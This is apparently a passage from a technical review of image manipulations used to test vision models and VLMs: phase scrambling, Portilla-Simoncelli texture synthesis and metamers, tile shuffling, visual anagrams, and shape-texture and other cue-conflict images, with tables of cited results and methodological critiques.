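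Mismatched image borders can also add stripes to the scrambled version. The Fourier transform treats an image as one tile in an endless repeating pattern, so the top of each copy touches the bottom of the next. In a photograph with sky above and grass below, this creates a sharp boundary that isn't in the scene. Scrambling spreads that boundary over the whole image as strong horizontal stripes, and a mismatch between left and right produces vertical ones. Galerne and colleagues avoid the stripes by first replacing the photograph with its periodic component, which keeps the detail but adds a smooth correction so that opposite borders match. Fading the borders into grey is simpler. With either method, the intact image needs the same treatment, or the correction becomes a difference between the two conditions.

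Scrambling can also be partial, so performance can be measured across a range of stimulus strengths to give a psychometric function. *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence* mixes original and random phases with a weight between 0 and 1. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), the benchmark from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* uses seven levels of phase noise, from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°.

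Difficulty does not rise evenly with the angle in degrees. If the added angles are spread evenly between −w and +w, the result is on average the original image at sin(w)/w of its contrast, with noise making up the rest. For the seven levels, this fraction is 100%, 95%, 83%, 64%, 41%, 19% and 0%. The first step therefore removes very little, and an auditor who wants to measure a threshold should put most of the levels between about 60° and 150°.

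### Scrambling as a test and as a control

In a scrambling test, the experimenter scrambles the image that the question is about and checks whether the observer can still answer. The 2021 benchmark does this with photographs from 16 categories. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that models now outperform people on some of the benchmark's distortions, so we can't assume that people do better on phase noise. The benchmark also measures whether models and people make mistakes on the same images, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) uses the phase-scrambled images to illustrate how uncertain that measure can be within a single distortion.

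Some evidence suggests that models that depend more on phase are also more sensitive to how parts are arranged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) scores vision models on pairs of images in which the same pieces form different objects. Models that did better on these pairs also depended more on phase. This correlation across models doesn't show that arrangement is the information any given model loses when an image is scrambled.

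A scrambled image can serve as a meaningless control with the same frequencies as the original. *Suppression of Face Perception during Saccadic Eye Movements* uses scrambled faces this way because they keep the average brightness and amplitudes of real faces.

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, scrambled a much smaller part of the image to test whether vision models trained without captions group written words by meaning. They drew each word on 96 photographs and made a control for each image by scrambling only the shape of the lettering, which left a textured patch in the same place and colour on the unchanged photograph. They then subtracted the model's vector for the control from its vector for the word and averaged the differences.

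In the two largest models, a country's capital was among the ten nearest words for 60% of countries, compared with 1.7% in an untrained network. The control made the measurement cleaner, but averaging the word images without subtracting anything gave the same overall pattern.

For a VLM, scrambled images can serve as the trials in which the object is absent. Suppose a model answers yes to "Is there a bicycle?" for 90% of photographs with a bicycle and for 40% of their scrambled versions. The 40% is the false-alarm rate, and d' is about 1.5. That probably overstates how well the model recognises bicycles, because a scrambled image is easier to reject than a photograph of a motorbike. A good audit would include both scrambled images and photographs of similar objects.

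### Objects in intact and scrambled rooms

Scrambling only the background tests whether a scene helps an observer recognise an object in it. Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh (2026) ran this test on people and vision models in *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior*. They used 3D simulation to place objects in indoor scenes, and showed each object in either the intact scene or a phase-scrambled version of that scene.

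People recognised the objects better in the intact scenes, according to the preprint *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?* The advantage was largest when recognition was hard, for instance when the object was partly hidden, crowded by other objects or seen from an unusual viewpoint. Conventional image classifiers did not show the same advantage. Models trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, came close to human accuracy, especially those built as vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

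The models were most like people when they answered by "language-guided inference", which compares the image with written descriptions of the possible objects and picks the best match.

The title calls these models VLMs, but CLIP doesn't generate answers, so the result is evidence about a kind of vision encoder that many VLMs use. A VLM might keep the encoder's sensitivity to context, lose it before generating an answer, or add to it through what its language model has learned about kitchens.

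The comparison also doesn't show why people did better in the intact scenes. The room may have helped them, but the scrambled background may also have made the task harder by surrounding the object with noise. An intact room also shows what the object is standing on and how far away it is, which could help even if the observer didn't know what kind of room it was. Adding a plain grey background would test whether the scrambled one hurts performance, and adding intact rooms of the wrong kind for the object would test whether the meaning of the room matters.

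In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) tested two VLMs that answer in text on 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens and forests. The models had to identify each object from eight options. Greying out everything but the object raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy from 62% to 71% and lowered InternVL3.5-14B's from 91% to 76%.

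The background seems to have distracted one model and helped the other, InternVL. It may have helped InternVL rule out wrong options rather than see the object better. The seven wrong options came from the seven other kinds of scene, so a model that recognised a kitchen could have ruled out most of them without looking at the object. Both models identified the scene in over 96% of the full photographs. Drawing the wrong options from the same kind of scene as the object would remove this shortcut.

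### Swapping phases inside image classifiers

Yıldırım applied the 1981 swap to the internal values of four image classifiers rather than to pixels. For 2,488 pairs of photographs from different classes, Yıldırım stopped the network at a chosen layer and combined the magnitudes of one image's internal values with the phases of the other's. The network then finished its calculation from this hybrid and picked one of 100 classes.

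What counts as a phase depends on the network. PRISM2D, an experimental network, uses complex numbers, and the phase is each number's angle. Ordinary networks use real numbers, so the closest equivalent is each number's sign. If one image gives [3, −1, 2] and the other gives [−2, −4, 1], the hybrid with the first image's magnitudes and the second's signs is [−3, −1, 2]. For some layers, Yıldırım also applied a Fourier transform across the grid of internal values and swapped the phases there, which is closer to the original experiment.

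After swapping phases or signs between images in the last block, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 picked the class of the image that supplied them in 91% of cases, ResNet-50 in 88%, PRISM2D in 76% and GFNet in 75%. Chance was 1%. Randomising the phases cut accuracy from about 78% to 2%, while giving all images the same average magnitudes hardly changed it.

ResNet-50 was an exception to the last result. It sets negative values to zero after each block, so the signs disappear and the information has to be in the magnitudes. Swapping signs worked only when done just before that step.

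Part of the effect is arithmetic. Yıldırım compares the directions of the internal vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between a hybrid and the image that supplied its signs was 0.7 to 0.8. Yıldırım proves that this must equal the cosine between the two sets of magnitudes, which would be about 0.64 even for two long lists of random, normally distributed numbers. A hybrid would therefore resemble the image that supplied its signs even if the network had learned nothing. Yıldırım relies on the changed predictions instead of the cosine, but an output layer that responds mainly to direction would tend to produce those changes anyway.

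The same swap on raw pixels changed the two smaller networks' predictions to the phase image's class only about 14% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 99% for VLMs, because Gavrikov and colleagues leave out answers that name neither object, whereas Yıldırım counts every hybrid, including those the network assigned to a third class. Small classifiers trained on clean photographs probably just fail on many of these odd-looking images.

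The experiment is relevant to VLMs because their vision encoders are usually transformers similar to ViT-B/16. If the signs of internal values carry much of an object's identity, a probe or edit that uses only their magnitudes could miss that information. But ViT-B/16 computes its answer from a single summary vector, while many VLMs pass vectors for the whole grid of patches to a language model. The experiment didn't include a merger, a language model or a question. The sign of an internal value is also different from the position of a stripe in the image, so these results don't predict how a VLM will answer about a scrambled photograph.

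### What a drop in accuracy leaves open

Suppose a VLM finds the bicycle in 95% of street photographs but does no better than chance once they are fully scrambled. The drop could mean that the model relies on the layout of the street, but it would also occur if the model relied on the outline of the bicycle or on a small patch of spokes that it would recognise anywhere. Scrambling removes all of these at once, along with any writing on the shop fronts. It also spreads detail evenly over the image, so that the smooth sky and the busy pavement look equally rough, and this change could also explain the drop.

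An answer that stays the same after full scrambling can be more informative, because it can't depend on the original edges or layout. It may come from colour, the mix of frequencies or the wording of the question. Galerne and colleagues found that scrambled images of pebbles, wet sand and several kinds of waves usually look equivalent to the originals, while those of brick walls, knots in wood and visible leaves do not. Roof tiles look equivalent only when photographed from far away. A model that still answers "sand" may be recognising the material correctly, so its answer is weak evidence of whether the model normally uses layout.

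Partial scrambling shows how much disruption a model tolerates, but it still weakens edges, objects and layout together. Separating their effects requires a manipulation that preserves at least one of them. For example, shuffling the tiles of a photograph keeps the edges inside each tile but changes their positions.

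## Synthesised textures and rearranged parts

Phase-scrambling a photograph of a brick wall leaves nothing that looks like a brick. Texture synthesis can make a new image with bricks of about the right size and mortar between them, but in different places. It removes the photograph's layout and keeps much of the local structure that scrambling destroys. Two simpler methods cut the image into tiles and rearrange them.

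### Portilla-Simoncelli synthesis

In the 1960s, the vision scientist Bela Julesz proposed that two textures look alike whenever they match on a limited set of measurements. Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, turned this idea into a four-step program for greyscale images.

1. Split the image by scale and orientation. Each filter responds to one kind of detail, such as fine vertical stripes or coarse diagonal ones, and produces a map of its responses across the image. The default settings in plenoptic, a free software package, use four scales and four orientations, which makes 16 maps.
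2. Measure a fixed set of statistics. Portilla and Simoncelli (1999), in *Texture Modeling and Synthesis using Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, list three groups: how the responses in one map relate to their neighbours, how the strengths of the responses (ignoring their signs) relate to strengths nearby and in other maps, and simple summaries of the pixel values, such as their average and spread. All of them are averages over the whole image.
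3. Start a new image from random noise.
4. Adjust its pixels a little at a time until its statistics match those of the photograph. A different starting noise leads to a different image with the same statistics.

The second group of statistics is the main difference between this method and phase scrambling. For example, two rows of filter responses might be [3, 3, −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] and [3, 0, 3, 0, 0, −3, 0, 0]. Multiplying each response by its neighbour and adding the products gives 0 for both rows. Without the minus signs, the first row gives 18 and the second still gives 0. The strong responses in the first row sit next to each other, as they would along an edge, and only the statistic that ignores signs detects this.

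Synthesis preserves the size, direction, contrast and spacing of repeated elements, along with short pieces of contour, but not long outlines, closed shapes or the positions of things. This loss hardly matters for real textures such as gravel. Vacher and Briand (2021), in *The Portilla-Simoncelli Texture Model*, judge that the results often pass for the original unless the viewer looks closely. But the method assumes that the texture is much the same everywhere, so a photograph of a street comes out as a jumble of window-like and pavement-like fragments. Even images collected as textures are often uneven. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, applied their own test of uniformity to the 5,640 images of the Describable Textures Dataset, and 599 passed.

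Newer methods use different statistics. In 2015 Leon Gatys and colleagues replaced the filters with the internal features of an image classifier, which gives 176,640 statistics and handles colour. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these textures keep most of the original's meaning, so they are less suitable for an experiment meant to remove the object. Zhao and Simoncelli trained a network to learn the statistics and needed only 512 for textures of similar or better quality. Their model can also blend two textures into a uniform intermediate one, whereas the 2015 method tends to produce a patchwork of both. A series of such blends, for instance from bark to gravel, would suit a threshold experiment.

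Averaging over the whole image discards the layout. To keep a rough layout, Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli computed the statistics separately in many overlapping windows. Their model, described in *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision*, takes 668 statistics from each window. The street then keeps its sky at the top and its pavement at the bottom, but a shop sign inside one window turns into letter-like strokes. To imitate peripheral vision, the windows get larger with distance from the point where a person is looking. At a scale of 0.5, a window 10 degrees from that point is 5 degrees wide. A VLM has no centre of gaze, so windows of equal size make more sense in an audit.

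### Metamers

Metamers are physically different images that an observer can't tell apart. The idea comes from colour vision, and *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Isaac Newton, who noted that a mixture of lights can match the colour of a single wavelength. The eye has three kinds of cone, so two lights that excite each kind by the same amount look identical, even if their wavelengths differ.

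A synthesised texture and its source are metamers for the model that supplied the statistics, because the model's measurements of the two images match. Testing whether they are also metamers for a person requires an experiment. Experimenters usually vary the size of the windows to find the critical scale, the largest at which people still can't tell the images apart.

The critical scale depends heavily on which images people compare. Freeman and Simoncelli found a value of about 0.5, but their participants only compared synthesised images with each other. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019) added comparisons with the original photographs. Participants saw three images in a row, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. When one of the two different images was an original, they did far better than chance at a scale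 of 0.5. The critical scale was about 0.36 for texture-like images such as grass and gravel, and 0.22 for scenes with things like faces, text and buildings.

Comparing synthesised images only with each other could mislead. Two samples of white noise, for example, are hard to tell apart, but neither looks like a street. Broderick and colleagues also found that people could distinguish two synthesised images at smaller window sizes if the synthesis had started from natural photographs rather than noise. The starting image had no such effect when people compared a synthesised image with the original.

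Some recent work uses the word "metamer" more loosely. In Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, 45 people looked at a photograph, waited five seconds, and then saw either the same photograph or a generated version for 200 milliseconds. A generated image counted as a metamer if the person answered "same". This test measures what people remember of a scene as well as what they can see.

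### Shuffling tiles

Shuffling cuts an image into a grid and puts the tiles back in a random order, which requires no statistics. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) trains a model to recover the original order of photographs cut into 3×3 grids. An auditor can use shuffling as a test by asking the same question about the intact and the shuffled image and comparing the answers. Larger tiles keep whole parts, such as a wheel or an ear, while smaller ones leave little more than texture.

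Shuffling an image's tiles adds false contours at the tile edges. A 3×3 grid puts four straight lines across the image, and real outlines stop at each of them. These lines may partly explain any drop in accuracy. One remedy is to put narrow grey gaps between the tiles in both the shuffled and the intact image, so that both have the same lines.

A random order leaves one tile in its original place on average, however many tiles there are, so it is better to use only orders in which every tile moves. The tile edges should also line up with the squares the model turns into tokens, or some tokens will mix pixels from two unrelated tiles. The smallest tile that fits both Qwen2.5-VL (28-pixel squares) and Qwen3-VL (32-pixel squares) is 224 pixels wide, which gives a 4×4 grid on an 896×896 image.

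Shuffling the visual tokens inside a model differs from shuffling the image, because the vision encoder has already processed the intact image and each token can carry information about its position and surroundings. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B lost little accuracy on four benchmarks when its visual tokens reached the language model in random order. On three of the benchmarks, compressing the whole image into a single token also reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that many of their questions require hardly any information about layout. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a shuffled photograph.

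### Visual anagrams

Shuffling a picture usually makes it look strange, and an observer may fail for that reason alone. A visual anagram avoids this problem because both arrangements of its patches form a recognisable object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* uses pairs such as a wolf and an elephant made from the same 16 square patches.

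An image generator makes both pictures at once. It starts from noise and removes a little at each step. To determine what to remove, it computes one correction that would make the current image more like a wolf and another that would make a rearranged version more like an elephant. It then undoes the rearrangement in the second correction, adds the two corrections together and applies the result. The finished patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

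The study has 72 pairs of images covering nine kinds of animal. A model scores a point only if it classifies both images in a pair correctly. A model that ignored the arrangement would give both images the same answer, so it could get half of the individual images right but would score zero on pairs. Random guessing among the nine options would get about 1.2% of pairs right.

| Model | Training | Pairs correct |
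|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs, sees only small regions | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |

Of the 86 models, those trained on captioned images or without labels did best, and the top ones came close to people, who saw each image for 750 milliseconds. The two ViT-B/16 models have the same basic architecture and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs (76.4% for the supervised one and 75.0% for SigLIP), yet their anagram scores differ by 54 points. With 72 pairs, the standard error of each score is about 5 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

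The cause of the difference is less certain. The anagrams look like paintings, and a model trained on captioned images from the web has probably encountered more paintings than one trained on labelled photographs. The score therefore depends on both sensitivity to arrangement and the ability to recognise animals in this style. If the two answers in a pair were independent, pair scores of 24% and 78% would correspond to single-image accuracies of 49% and 88%. The models also answered in different ways: SigLIP compared the image with written category names, while the supervised model chose through its ImageNet classes. Reporting single-image accuracy next to the pair score would help.

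An experiment inside DINOv2 gives better evidence that arrangement matters. When the researchers let each patch exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the anagram score collapsed, most of all when they restricted the middle layers. Allowing only the longer-range exchanges left the score almost unchanged. A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), found that high-scoring models preserve information about position into their deeper layers.

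Anagrams also have seams, and a model might in principle recognise an animal from the way two patches meet. The BagNet results are some evidence against this. All three BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, although their view, at most 33 pixels wide, is enough to cover a join between patches. This evidence is not conclusive, because BagNets are also weaker classifiers in general.

The study tested image classifiers and encoders, including the SigLIP type that some VLMs use, but no VLM that answers in text.

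### Comparing texture representations with people

De Paolis and colleagues compared how networks and people respond to synthesised textures. They made three new versions of each image in the Describable Textures Dataset: a simple black-and-white pattern, a Portilla-Simoncelli texture and a texture made by the 2015 method. They gave the originals and the new versions to VGG-19, an older image classifier, and to the transformers CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT.

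They then checked whether an image's nearest neighbours stayed the same from one kind of texture to another. On a scale where 1 means one set of neighbours fully predicts the other, CLIP scored at least 0.9 between the originals and the two richer kinds of synthesis, and about 0.35 between these and the simple patterns. The other two transformers gave similar results, while VGG-19 scored around 0.1 at best.

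Fifty-one people saw three greyscale textures for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. They easily spotted the simple patterns but had more trouble telling apart the originals and the two richer syntheses. Their results correlated with those of the three transformers but not with those of VGG-19.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four kinds of texture make only six pairs and each correlation therefore rests on six points. The two measures also differ. If synthesis shifted every image's vector by the same amount, the neighbours would stay the same, but CLIP could still separate originals from syntheses perfectly. The experiment shows that CLIP keeps much of what distinguishes one texture from another, but it does not show that synthesised textures are metamers for CLIP.

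A network can be good at recognising objects without treating texture as humans do. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) grouped the same dataset using texture statistics from each of 12 image classifiers. The best grouping recovered about half of the information in the human labels, and a network's performance on this task was unrelated to its score on a benchmark of brain-like object recognition.

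### Matching textures, materials and shapes

For VLMs that answer in text, the most direct evidence comes from matching tasks. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) showed models an image with four panels and asked which of panels B, C and D had the same texture as panel A. Guessing gives 33% accuracy. One version used flat textures cut to different shapes. Another used realistic 3D objects and varied the object, background and lighting but kept the material the same.

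| Observer | Flat texture, new shape and background | 3D material, new object and background |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 82% |
| Grok-2 | 82% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60% | 59% |

Eppel and colleagues conclude that leading models approach human performance on 3D materials but fall well short of it on simpler flat textures, perhaps because their training images are mostly of real scenes. The table only partly supports this. GPT-4o nearly matched people on materials, but five of the seven models did worse on materials than on flat textures. The gap between models and people is smaller on materials partly because people find them harder too.

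The effect of backgrounds is clearer with the flat textures. On a black background, with the shape still changing, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91% and GPT-4o 93%. With a second texture behind the first, their scores fell by 9 and 5 points, while people's fell by only one. When asked to explain their answers, models sometimes confused the texture with properties of the background or the outline.

In a similar test of shapes, the matching panel showed the same outline with a new rotation, filling and background. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 79% of outlines that came from familiar objects but only 63% of irregular ones taken from patches of colour in photographs. People got essentially all of them right. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the irregular shapes rose from 58% when it compared the panels directly to 68% when it described each shape separately and a second model chose from the descriptions alone.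 At least some of the errors must therefore come from comparing the panels rather than from seeing them. These models are now out of date, and the task would be worth repeating.

### Slant from texture

People also use texture to judge depth. On a tiled floor, the tiles look smaller and flatter with distance, and this gradual change shows how the floor slopes. Synthesis over the whole image would remove this change, because every part of the result has the same statistics.

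Zhang and colleagues tested this cue on its own. Their images have no shading or outlines and show two flat surfaces covered in polka dots that meet at a fold, like an open greeting card. They varied the slant, the field of view and whether the fold was a ridge or a valley. In earlier experiments with such images, people's judgements varied with the image but underestimated the slant, averaging about 0.56 of the true value. People also judged ridges to be steeper than valleys and told the two apart 86% of the time.

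Qwen2.5-VL-3B repeatedly gave the same three numbers, and the 12 other models Zhang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also favoured a few values. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45° for 301 of 400 images. No model scored above 0.16 on the scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Longer explanations, labelled examples and a different answer format made no consistent difference.

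Their explanation is that the models encode the slant but fail to express a continuous quantity in words. The internal evidence that the models encode it is good. The simple readout that recovered the slant from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's visual tokens worked even better in two other open models. But the difficulty is probably not limited to producing numbers, because the 12 models were also at chance when telling a ridge from a valley, with 46 to 58% correct, and that needs only one of two words. A probe could tell ridges from valleys in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 96% accuracy.

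Training Qwen for 100 passes through 2,000 labelled images cut its average error from 48.3° to 4.7°, and it then told ridges from valleys 96.8% of the time. A useful further test would show two surfaces and ask which is steeper. This would avoid numerical answers and allow an ordinary threshold measurement.

### An experiment with synthesised textures

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown Portilla-Simoncelli textures to a VLM that answers in text. The closest work used CLIP, which outputs only vectors. Such an experiment would need fairly few resources.

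The experiment could start from 200 new greyscale photographs of ten objects with distinctive surfaces, such as tigers, pineapples and basketballs. Each photograph would appear intact, phase-scrambled, and as a texture synthesised over the whole image. It would also appear as textures synthesised in windows of a half, a quarter and an eighth of the image's width, and as a 4×4 grid of tiles separated by grey gaps, both in order and shuffled. With 200 photographs, the standard error at 50% accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points. Wallis and colleagues found that synthesis matched the target statistics less closely for scenes than for textures, so the experimenter should record the remaining mismatch for every image.

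The model would answer two questions in separate chats. The first is which of the ten objects the image came from, and the second is whether it shows a whole object or only a pattern. Both are necessary because anyone looking at a sheet of stripes with no orange could sensibly answer "tiger" to the first question without seeing a tiger. The expected accuracy on the first question would be roughly as follows.

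| Image | If the model relies on local texture | If it relies on arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, with or without gaps | High | High |
| Phase-scrambled | Near 10% (chance) | Near 10% |
| Texture from the whole image | High | Near 10% |
| Textures in windows | High at every size | Rises as the windows shrink |
| Shuffled tiles | High | Lower, though large parts may still help |

Recent VLMs will probably fall between the two columns, since people can also recognise a tiger from its stripes. That makes the second question more informative. Reporting a whole tiger in a synthesised texture is a false alarm, and a model's false-alarm rate can be combined with its hit rate on intact photographs to calculate d'. People should answer the same questions about the same images, with no time limit.

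The anagrams could go into the same experiment, with each of the 144 images in its own chat and the nine animals as options. If the VLM is built on a SigLIP encoder, its pair score can be compared with the encoder's. If the encoder got 78% of the pairs right and the VLM only 30%, most of the VLM's errors would have to arise after the encoder.

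## Images in which two cues name different objects

Phase scrambling and texture synthesis remove one kind of information from an image, whereas a cue-conflict image keeps two kinds that indicate different objects. The experimenter combines a cue from a picture of one object with a different cue from a picture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The observer names one object, and the answer shows which cue had more influence. J. Ridley Stroop used the same idea in 1935, when he asked people to name the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour.

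### Counting the answers

Over many images, the bias towards a cue is a share of the answers:

bias towards cue A = answers that match cue A ÷ answers that match any cue

Suppose a model sees 1,000 images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. It names the shape's object 600 times, the texture's object 200 times and some third object 200 times. Its shape bias, which leaves out the third-object answers, is 600 ÷ 800, or 75%. Another model names the shape's object 60 times, the texture's object 20 times and a third object 920 times. Its shape bias is also 75%, although it recognised one of the two objects in only 80 images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the formula for this reason in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*.

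A report needs to give the share of answers that match neither cue. An observer who guesses at random among 16 options has an expected bias of 50%, the same as one who recognises both objects and picks each equally often, but the guesser names neither object on 87.5% of trials.

A bias can also rise because a model got worse. If the first model's shape answers fell from 600 to 500 and its texture answers from 200 to 50, its shape bias would rise from 75% to 91%. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. As they reduced the precision of the stored weights, shape bias on the standard conflict images increased and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

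### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the standard images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* using style transfer, which adjusts an image until its texture statistics match one picture while its layout stays close to another. The set has 1,280 images covering 16 kinds of object. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape in 95.9% and the classifier ResNet-50 chose it in 22.1%. Training the same network on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings raised its share to 81%, so the original training images were a large part of the cause of its texture bias.

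Later researchers have found several problems with these images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a classifier more texture than shape to use. Some textures also contain shapes. For example, the "bottle" texture is made up of many whole bottles. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

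Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the texture in the standard images. Agreement among participants was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49 when the researchers used new images that people and models recognise more easily, and a score based on how highly a model ranks the right label. Because both the images and the score changed, it's hard to say how much each contributed.

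A model that prefers one cue when two conflict does not necessarily depend on that cue in ordinary photographs. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also draws this distinction. Burgert and colleagues measured dependence by removing one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, but only 28% when they cut the photograph into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the tiles. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. By this measure, the network depended mainly on small pieces of shape, although networks of this type choose texture when shape and texture conflict.

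In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested VLMs on the standard images. The models' shape biases on multiple-choice questions ranged from 53% to 74%. Most were higher than that of CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder many of the models use, which has a shape bias of roughly 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that VLMs are more biased towards shape than vision encoders are.

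Its direct comparison supports this only weakly. Of 11 VLMs, five had a higher shape bias than the exact encoder they contain and six had a lower one, with differences from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points. Four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. The language model evidently changes the balance between the cues, but not consistently in favour of shape.

Changing the prompt moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. The most effective prompts came from an automatic search on the test images, so the range might be narrower on new images. People can't fully switch cues on request either. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, participants still chose the shape about 70% of the time.

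A test that uses conflict images can let a model name both cues instead of making it choose one. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues ask about an object's shape and the surrounding scene separately, so a model can get credit for recognising both.

### Seven conflicts and fifteen models

The broadest test so far is the November 2026 study by Gavrikov and colleagues, which covers seven conflicts but not shape against texture. They collected about 20 photographs of each of 32 kinds of object and set 16 kinds aside for testing. For a conflict with two cues, every ordered pair of different test kinds appears in seven images, for a total of 16 × 15 × 7 = 1,680 images.

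Three of the conflicts are about position: left against right, top against bottom, and a photograph in front against one partly hidden behind it. A fourth puts the brightness patterns of three photographs into the red, green and blue channels of one image. It requires 10,080 images because there are more combinations. The others set low spatial frequencies against high ones, amplitude against phase, and a depicted object against a word printed over it.

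The test covered 15 open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, with up to 38 billion parameters. They answered "Which option best describes the image?" by picking from 16 shuffled options, without reasoning first. People answered the same question on their phones, with eight options. The number of options probably matters little, since cutting it to eight for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, changed that model's biases by less than four points.

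The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the named cue, among those that matched any cue.

| Cue (and its rival) | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Range of all 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (right) | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 53.3 | 42.7–72.2 |
| Top (bottom) | 50.5 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 62.3 | 34.8–71.8 |
| Foreground | 59.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.9 | 51.5–56.5 |
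| Green (red, blue) | 71.2 | 57.8 | 55.3 | 47.1 | 45.9–60.9 |
| Low frequencies (high) | 79.5 | 44.1 | 60.4 | 55.8 | 42.1–61.0 |
| Phase (amplitude) | 97.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.7–100 |
| Object (text) | 67.5 | 93.4 | 56.7 | 88.0 | 29.4–99.0 |

People and models agree almost completely when an image takes its phase from one object and its amplitudes from another, but mostly because the object supplying the amplitudes is nearly invisible. Depending on the conflict, 9.3 to 14.7% of people's answers named one of the six objects that weren't in the image, or 1.6 to 2.5% per wrong option. The amplitude object got about 2.2 to 2.4% of all answers, so guessing could explain most or all of its share. When four of the models wrote captions instead, none ever mentioned it. A conflict is weak evidence of how an observer weighs two cues if the observer can recognise only one of them.

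The hybrid images in this study combine the low spatial frequencies of one photograph, which carry its coarse layout, with the high frequencies of another, which carry its fine detail. Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva used this design to study human vision in the 1990s. Up close, a person mostly sees the object in the fine detail, and from across a room they see only the coarse one. In this study, the coarse photograph supplied all frequencies below 15% of the maximum along each axis, meaning patterns that take more than about 13 pixels to repeat.

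That cutoff largely determines the result. The four models tested chose the fine object in at least 98.7% of valid answers at a 5% cutoff and the coarse object in 93 to 96% at 30%. Testing a single cutoff gives only one point on a psychometric function. A better summary would be the cutoff at which an observer chooses each object equally often, but finding it would require testing several more cutoffs between 5% and 30%.

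The gap between people and models in the table could also come largely from viewing conditions. Phone screens are small and the researchers couldn't control how far away people held them, which probably favoured the coarse object. Giving a model fewer visual tokens has a similar effect. Gemma-4-E4B chose the coarse object 42.1% of the time with its default budget of 1,120 tokens and 80.5% of the time with 70 tokens, which is about the same as people.

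When the object in an image conflicted with a printed word, small models mostly named the word and large ones the object. The share of object answers rose from 29.4% in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 96.5% in the largest, and from 39.5% to 95.2% across the InternVL3.5 family. For people, it was 67.5%. The wording of the question also mattered a lot. Across ten neutral versions, Qwen3.5-9B's share of object answers ranged from 68.8%, about the same as people's, to 99.0%.

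A model with a bias near 50% can still strongly favor one object in each image. Gavrikov and colleagues also measured how a model divides its probability between the objects in an image. With two cues, their score is 1 minus the difference between the two shares, so a 90–10 split scores 0.2 and an even split scores 1. Gemma-4-E4B scored only 0.03 to 0.05 on the hybrid images at every token budget. It gave nearly all the probability to one object each time, even as its overall preference moved from fine to coarse.

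### Where steering fails

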